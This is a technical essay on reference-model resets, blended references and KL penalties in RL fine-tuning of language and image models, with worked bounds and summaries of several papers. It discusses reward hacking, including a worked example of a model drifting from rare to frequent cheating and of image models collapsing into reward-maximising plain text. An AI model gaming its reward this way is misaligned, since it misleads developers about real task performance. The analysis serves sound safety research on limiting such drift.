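*Scaling Up RL* describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the model's updates shrank. The researchers responded with hard resets, in which they made a recent version of the model the new reference and cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages that set the size of each update. They did this mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply when they extended the first run without a reset, but scores kept rising when they reset and continued with the same settings.

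They kept the penalty because they found that it stabilised training and preserved variety in the model's answers, especially since their starting model could already reason coherently. A reset keeps a penalty in place but stops penalising the model for improvements it has already made. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports resets on a fixed schedule. In the first RL stage, β was 0.001 and the latest model replaced the reference every 400 steps.

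With a frozen reference, training should slow somewhat as the model nears its optimum. NVIDIA's run may have stalled for a different reason, because its β was only 0.0001, which gives a cap of 10,000 nats for a reward range of 1. The researchers also put the low-noise KL estimator in the loss, and its estimates can spike. If the model samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.01% and the reference gives 50%, the estimate for that token is about 4,990.

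NVIDIA's results don't show how much the new reference itself contributed. Every hard reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and several later runs changed the data, the reward or the number of answers per prompt.

Another reason to move the reference is that a frozen one keeps good answers rare if the original model almost never gives them. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, an answer that the original gives once in a billion tries will still appear less than once in 45,000 tries, however good it is.

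*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* describes a related problem in DPO. The training signal from a pair of answers weakens as the model shifts towards the better one, relative to the reference. Suppose the original model is the reference and favours the worse of two long answers by 50 nats. At β = 0.1, by the time the model being trained rates the two answers equally, the signal has fallen to about 1.3% of its initial strength. Updating the reference restores the signal.

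The paper tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained in easy, medium and hard stages. Updating the reference after each stage cut the rate of invented objects on one test from 9.7% to 7.0%, and the rate of hallucinated answers on another from 37.5% to 32.3%. The tests are small, so these gains amount to only eight of 300 descriptions and five of 96 answers. When the comparisons were in random order, the rate of invented objects was 9.0% with or without updates.

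Sometimes the developer wants a change too large for any tight cap to allow. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai instead of English. During training, they raised the share of reasoning steps that had to be in the target language from 10% to 95%. Switching from English to Thai changes nearly every word, so the KL is very large even if the reasoning stays the same.

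Wang and colleagues found that an early KL penalty slowed the switch. They therefore made the current model the new reference whenever the KL loss passed 0.2, and then applied a penalty with β = 0.001. If that loss is averaged per token, as is common, a loss of 0.2 adds up to about 820 nats over a 4,096-token answer.

They also tested the method without the resets and the KL penalty together, and performance fell substantially. This suggests that some restraint helps late in training, but it doesn't show that resets are better than a frozen reference. Testing that would require a run with the same penalty but no resets.

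### What each reset costs

At the exact optimum, each stretch of training between resets can raise an answer's log density ratio by up to R/β. These increases add up, so K resets raise the limit from R/β to (K + 1)·R/β.

Resets make little practical difference to a cap that is already very loose. For a reward range of 1, each reset adds 1,000 nats to the cap at DeepSeek's β and 10,000 at NVIDIA's. Resets matter much more when the penalty is strong. Without a reset, no answer can become more than 10 times as likely at β = 0.434, which matches a 0.1-quantilizer. One reset raises that limit to 100, and five raise it to a million.

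A developer who knows the number of resets in advance can raise β to compensate. The developer can also treat each reset as choosing a new original model and apply the cap to drift from that model. This is reasonable if the new reference has passed the same tests that gave the developer confidence in the old one. Resetting because scores have fallen or KL has spiked is risky, since the new reference may already have the fault that caused the trouble. In that case, the developer should at least pick a version from before the problem appeared.

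### Penalising both models

The developer can instead keep π0 in the objective permanently and add a penalty to the previous model. Round t then maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) − η·KL(π‖πt−1),

where η is the strength of the pull toward the previous model. Let α = η/(β + η), the previous model's share of the total penalty. For any answer, the two penalties add up to

β·log(π/π0) + η·log(π/πt−1) = (β + η)·log π − β·log π0 − η·log πt−1.

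Apart from a constant, this is a single penalty of strength β + η to a blended reference proportional to π0^(1−α)·πt−1^α. The tilted-policy formula then gives the exact update:

πt ∝ π0^(1−α)·πt−1^α·exp(r/(β + η)).

Suppose the reward stays fixed and the previous model was π0·exp(s·r), up to normalisation, for some number s. The update replaces s with αs + 1/(β + η). This leaves s unchanged only when s = 1/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance from 1/β by α. Starting from the original model, where s = 0, the result after t rounds is

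πt ∝ π0·exp((1 − α^t)·r/β).

The model converges to π0·exp(r/β), the same optimum as with a frozen reference. The second penalty only affects how quickly it gets there. In the three-answer example with β = η = 0.217, the distance to this optimum halves every round.

| Round | A | B | C | Total drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 22% | 8% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 18% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 42% | 32% | 26% | 0.94 |
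| 5 | 35% | 32% | 33% | 1.25 |
| Limit | 32% | 32% | 36% | 1.36 |

If the reward changes from round to round, the same calculation gives

πt ∝ π0·exp(r̄/β), with r̄ = (1 − α)·(r_t + α·r_t−1 + α²·r_t−2 + …).

This is the frozen-reference optimum for r̄, a running average of past rewards with more weight on recent ones. The weights add up to at most one, so if every reward has a range of at most R, r̄ does too. The R/β cap therefore still holds, as does the limit of exp(R/β) on the density ratio. The penalty needed to match a quantilizer is still β = R/log(1/q) for any η.

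Independent errors in the rounds' rewards partly cancel, as they do with a fully moving reference, but here drift stays capped. Setting η to 3β eventually reduces the typical error to 38% of the error that a single round's reward would produce.

When training doesn't reach the exact optimum, the check after each round should compare the new model with the original on reward minus β·KL from π0, leaving out the η term. This keeps the R/β guarantee. If the check included the η term, a new model could beat the original just by staying close to πt−1, which the original may be far from.

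### Oscillation and collapse

Chen and colleagues study the same blended reference with a reward that depends on the model. They use Identity Preference Optimisation, a relative of DPO in which an answer's reward is its chance of beating another sampled answer. A fraction λ of the sampled answers come from the latest model and the rest from a fixed source. Since the reward is a probability, its range is at most 1, and the cap is 1/β in every round.

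Their α has the same meaning as above, but their β is the inverse of the total penalty strength, β + η. After conversion, their condition for convergence to a single policy from any starting point is

α + λN/(2(β + η)) < 1.

N is the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, of the table of win probabilities after subtracting one half from every entry. Multiplying through by β + η simplifies the condition to

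β > λN/2.

The convergence condition doesn't depend on the pull toward the previous model, so a strong enough penalty to the original guarantees convergence by itself. For example, if three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, N is 0.69. If all the sampled answers also come from the latest model, any β above 0.35 guarantees convergence.

Weaker penalties may also be enough. For a three-way cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability ½ + a, and a fixed reference and fixed source that give all three equal probability, Chen and colleagues also derive a condition for oscillation. Converted and simplified, it is

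a²λ²/3 > β·(β + 2η).

With β = 0, this always holds if the model supplies any of the sampled answers, so a fully moving reference never settles. A frozen reference can oscillate too. In the 90% cycle with λ = 1, β = 0.1 is too weak to prevent oscillation, although the cap keeps the swings within 10 nats of the original. If we add a penalty of η = 0.3 to the previous model, a loop that starts near the even split settles down.

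Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller α for stability. This is good advice if the total penalty is fixed, because a larger α then weakens the penalty to the original model. But if the developer keeps β fixed and adds η on top, oscillation becomes less likely even though α rises.

When preferences are consistent, the model can collapse onto one answer. Chen and colleagues prove that at α = 1, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, falls in every round from some point on and approaches zero. For smaller α, the degree of concentration depends on a ratio they write as βλ/(1 − α). In the notation used here, this is λ/β, so η drops out again. If the penalty to the original is weak, the model can collapse almost completely even though π0 stays in the objective.

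They simulated these updates using HelpSteer, a public set of 35,331 model responses that people had rated on several qualities. For each prompt, they converted the rating differences among four responses into win probabilities. This gave 118 sets of circular preferences and 4,924 consistent ones. Every simulation began with the four responses equally likely and ran for 3,000 rounds. On average, raising α or λ/(β + η) made the oscillations larger for circular preferences and drove entropy toward zero for consistent ones. The simulations applied the update formula directly, without training a language model.

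Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that a more diverse reference model "cannot fundamentally prevent long-run concentration", because repeated rounds dilute the influence of any fixed source. This is compatible with the R/β cap, because a model can concentrate on one answer without drifting far. For example, a model that starts with four equally likely answers and ends up always giving one of them has drifted log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is well within a cap of 10 nats.

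The dilution argument is wrong for α below 1. Each round multiplies the original model's earlier contribution by α, but it also adds a fresh contribution of 1 − α. If training started from π0, the total exponent on π0 is still 1 after t rounds. If training started from some other policy, only that policy's influence fades.

A case with two answers shows that the reference matters. Suppose the better answer always wins, but the original model gives it only once in a million tries. Let β = η = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. The theorem in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives a lower limit on the top answer's eventual probability that doesn't depend on the reference. Here that limit is 60%. But the better answer's reward is only 0.5 higher, so its odds can rise by a factor of at most exp(0.5/0.05), about 22,000, and the model ends up giving it 2.2% of the time. The theorem therefore can't hold for every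 reference, although it can describe cases like the HelpSteer simulations, where all answers started equally likely.

### Stopping the reference at a set distance

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, considered adding a penalty for drifting from the original model but worried that it would hold back exploration, so they limited the reference's movement instead. They worked with diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in steps. In most of their experiments, the current model replaces the reference every 32, 64 or 128 training steps until the reference's estimated divergence from the original passes a threshold. The reference then stays fixed.

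They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, and used five automatic scorers to compare its images with the original model's. The table gives the average win rates.

| Training method | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| DPO with a frozen reference | 69.4% |
| Frozen reference, β cut to a fifth | 69.5% |
| Reference sent back to the original at the threshold | 69.6% |
| Reference stopped at the threshold | 76.8% |

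As in the maths and summarisation experiments, weakening the penalty to a frozen reference didn't reproduce the benefit of moving the reference. Without the threshold, frequent updates ruined the images.

How well this approach limits total drift depends on how the developer measures the reference's distance from the original model, π0. If no answer is more than M times as likely under the reference as under π0, then at the exact optimum no answer is more than M·exp(R/β) times as likely as under π0, and total drift is at most log M + R/β. Capping the reference's KL from π0 instead limits drift much less effectively.

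Suppose the original model cheats once in a billion answers and the reference has moved to cheating 1% of the time. The reference's KL from the original is only 0.15 nats. If the reward is 1 for cheating and 0 for honesty, and β = 0.217, the next model cheats 50% of the time. Its KL is 1.6 nats from the reference but 9.7 nats from the original. With the original model as the reference and the same β, it would have cheated once in ten million answers.

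A KL limit of δ on the reference still gives a finite cap at the exact optimum:

KL(π‖π0) ≤ R/β + exp(R/β)·(δ + 1/e).

In this example, the formula allows 56 nats. A developer who wants a useful guarantee should limit the reference's density ratio or keep a direct penalty to the original.

Kang and colleagues approximate the KL in this formula by comparing how well the reference and the original remove noise from a small batch of preferred training images. Their estimate could therefore miss strange images that the reference has started to produce but that aren't in the training data. Their rule also stops the reference only after it has crossed the threshold. Testing each candidate reference before adopting it would avoid this.

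### A second penalty in image generation

In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the penalty that Kang and colleagues rejected. Their reference is a slow-moving average of the current model's weights, and a separate KL penalty discourages the current model from drifting away from the original. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow detailed prompts and draw legible text.

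The fixed anchor is the original model with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Without guidance, the original model makes much worse images, and a strong penalty would pull the new model toward them. Any cap therefore limits drift from the guided model, which is closer to what people use.

Zhu and colleagues checked for reward hacking by scoring images for unrelated prompts with ImageReward, a human preference model not used in training. The next table covers the text-drawing task. DiffusionNFT is an earlier method with a moving reference, and Flow-GRPO adapts GRPO to image generation.

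| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.87 |

DiffusionNFT drew text most accurately but badly damaged general image quality. The two methods with a KL penalty avoided this damage but drew text somewhat less accurately. Flow-GRPO with its penalty did at least as well on both measures as the new method from Zhu and colleagues, but they report that theirs trains much faster.

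The methods differ in many ways, so the ablations are better evidence of the reference's effect than comparisons between methods. When the reference followed the current model more quickly, the reward rose faster, but KL from the original became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which earned high reward but left out the rest of the prompt. A stronger penalty to the original slowed training and generally gave better-looking images. This supports Kang and colleagues' claim that such a penalty restrains learning, though here it also protected image quality.

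Zhu and colleagues partly offset the slowdown by multiplying the penalty on each image by its reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. Poor images can then change freely, while the penalty is strongest on high-scoring images, where reward hacking is most likely. This sped up training with little loss of quality, but it weakens the guarantee because an image with zero reward has no penalty. Keeping the multiplier at 0.2 or higher, for example, would restore a cap on the divergence that the penalty measures, at five times the usual R/β.
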